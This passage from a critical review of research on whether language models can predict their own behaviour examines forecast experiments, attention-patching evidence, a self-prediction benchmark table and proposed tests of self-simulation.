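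GPT-5.2's forecasts of the answers it would give after reasoning were much closer to those answers than its immediate answers were. If the model were simply forecasting its immediate answers, the two should be equally far off. The researchers conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour without doing the reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the model could score well by assuming that reasoning makes it less certain, without any idea of which option it will prefer. The distance measure is the KL divergence, which heavily penalises a forecast that gives a low probability to something likely. Suppose the model gives option A 60% after reasoning and 95% when it answers immediately, and its forecast is 70%. The divergence is 0.56 for the immediate answer and 0.02 for the forecast, but a constant forecast of 50% would also score 0.02. Comparing the model's forecasts with a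 constant forecast would settle this.

The researchers then translated Qwen3-32B's activations at each layer into a preference between the two options. In a sample dilemma, the preferences for the forecast and the immediate answer diverged at layer 60. At that layer, the last token's attention was spread more widely over the prompt when the model was forecasting, with 0.8% going to the token itself, compared with 5.9% when the model answered immediately. Copying the wider pattern into the immediate run produced 23.9% of the difference between the two outputs.

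The paper calls this spreading of attention "attention diffusion" and suggests that it makes the network consider the dilemma more broadly, as written reasoning would. The entropy of the attention is 0 when all of it goes to one token and grows as it spreads. Across all the dilemmas, entropy differed by 0.53 on average between the two runs. The paper contradicts itself about which run should have the higher entropy, but it should be the one with wider attention.

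This is weak evidence for a mechanism. Three-quarters of the difference remains unexplained, and the researchers studied only one layer of one model. The two prompts are also worded differently, and a longer or more complicated instruction could spread attention without any self-prediction. Even if the effect is real, it shows only where the network attends, not how it uses that information to make the right forecast.

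The scores on the benchmark as a whole don't suggest a single general ability either.

| Model | Predicting a word of its answer | Predicting its reasoned choice | Recognising its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.4 | 70.3 | 42.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57.0 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o | 55.8 | 63.0 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.6 | 64.0 | 46.3 |
| Hermes 4 405B | 38.2 | 54.1 | 36.3 |

Llama was the best at predicting its words and its choices but only average at recognising which prompt had produced a text. The paper gives two different numbers of options for the recognition task, so guessing would score either 20% or 33%. A model with one broad picture of its own behaviour should probably do well on all three tasks.

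### Does self-simulation fit the pattern?

Self-simulation fits the evidence on short answers well. It would explain why accuracy in the 2024 results fell from the first word to the third, and it agrees with the finding that probes are less accurate at predicting ordinary text further ahead. The best evidence from inside a network is still Guo and colleagues' patching test, in which changes to a model's answer with a hint also changed its explanation.

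That test doesn't show the two steps separately, but the Fuji example suggests a way to do so. If the network first arrives at "Fuji" and then finds its second letter, "Fuji" should be readable from the middle layers while the model answers the hypothetical question. Swapping in the activations for "Rainier" should change the reply from "u" to "a". Neither Binder and colleagues nor Naphade and colleagues did this.

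A success would show how the model gets the answer, but not that it has special insight into itself. Singh and colleagues point out that a model's forward pass already works with its own representations, while a second model has to learn how its representations correspond to the first model's. They argue that this architecture gives a model an advantage in explaining its own internal states. The same reasoning would apply to a forecast that uses the network's ordinary answer.

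Self-simulation fits the failures on long answers less well. A network can't work through 500 tokens in one pass, but it doesn't need to, since probes can recover some information about an answer's length, content and accuracy before the first token. This information may have been too weak to beat the baseline. An average error of 42 tokens on a maths answer is better than a guess but would often put the answer in the wrong range. Or the information may have been good enough, but training didn't teach the models to use it in their replies. The second explanation is plausible for correctness, because models trained to say whether they know an answer learn to rank questions well.

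Rhymes could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could show a large model the first line of a couplet and ask it to predict the last word of the line it would write next, and a word from the middle of that line. The middle word should be easier to predict if models work through their answers token by token, because it comes sooner. If they can report whatever the network has already settled, they should do better on the rhyme. Researchers would have to account for how much the first line narrows the choice of each word, for instance by having a second model guess the same words.
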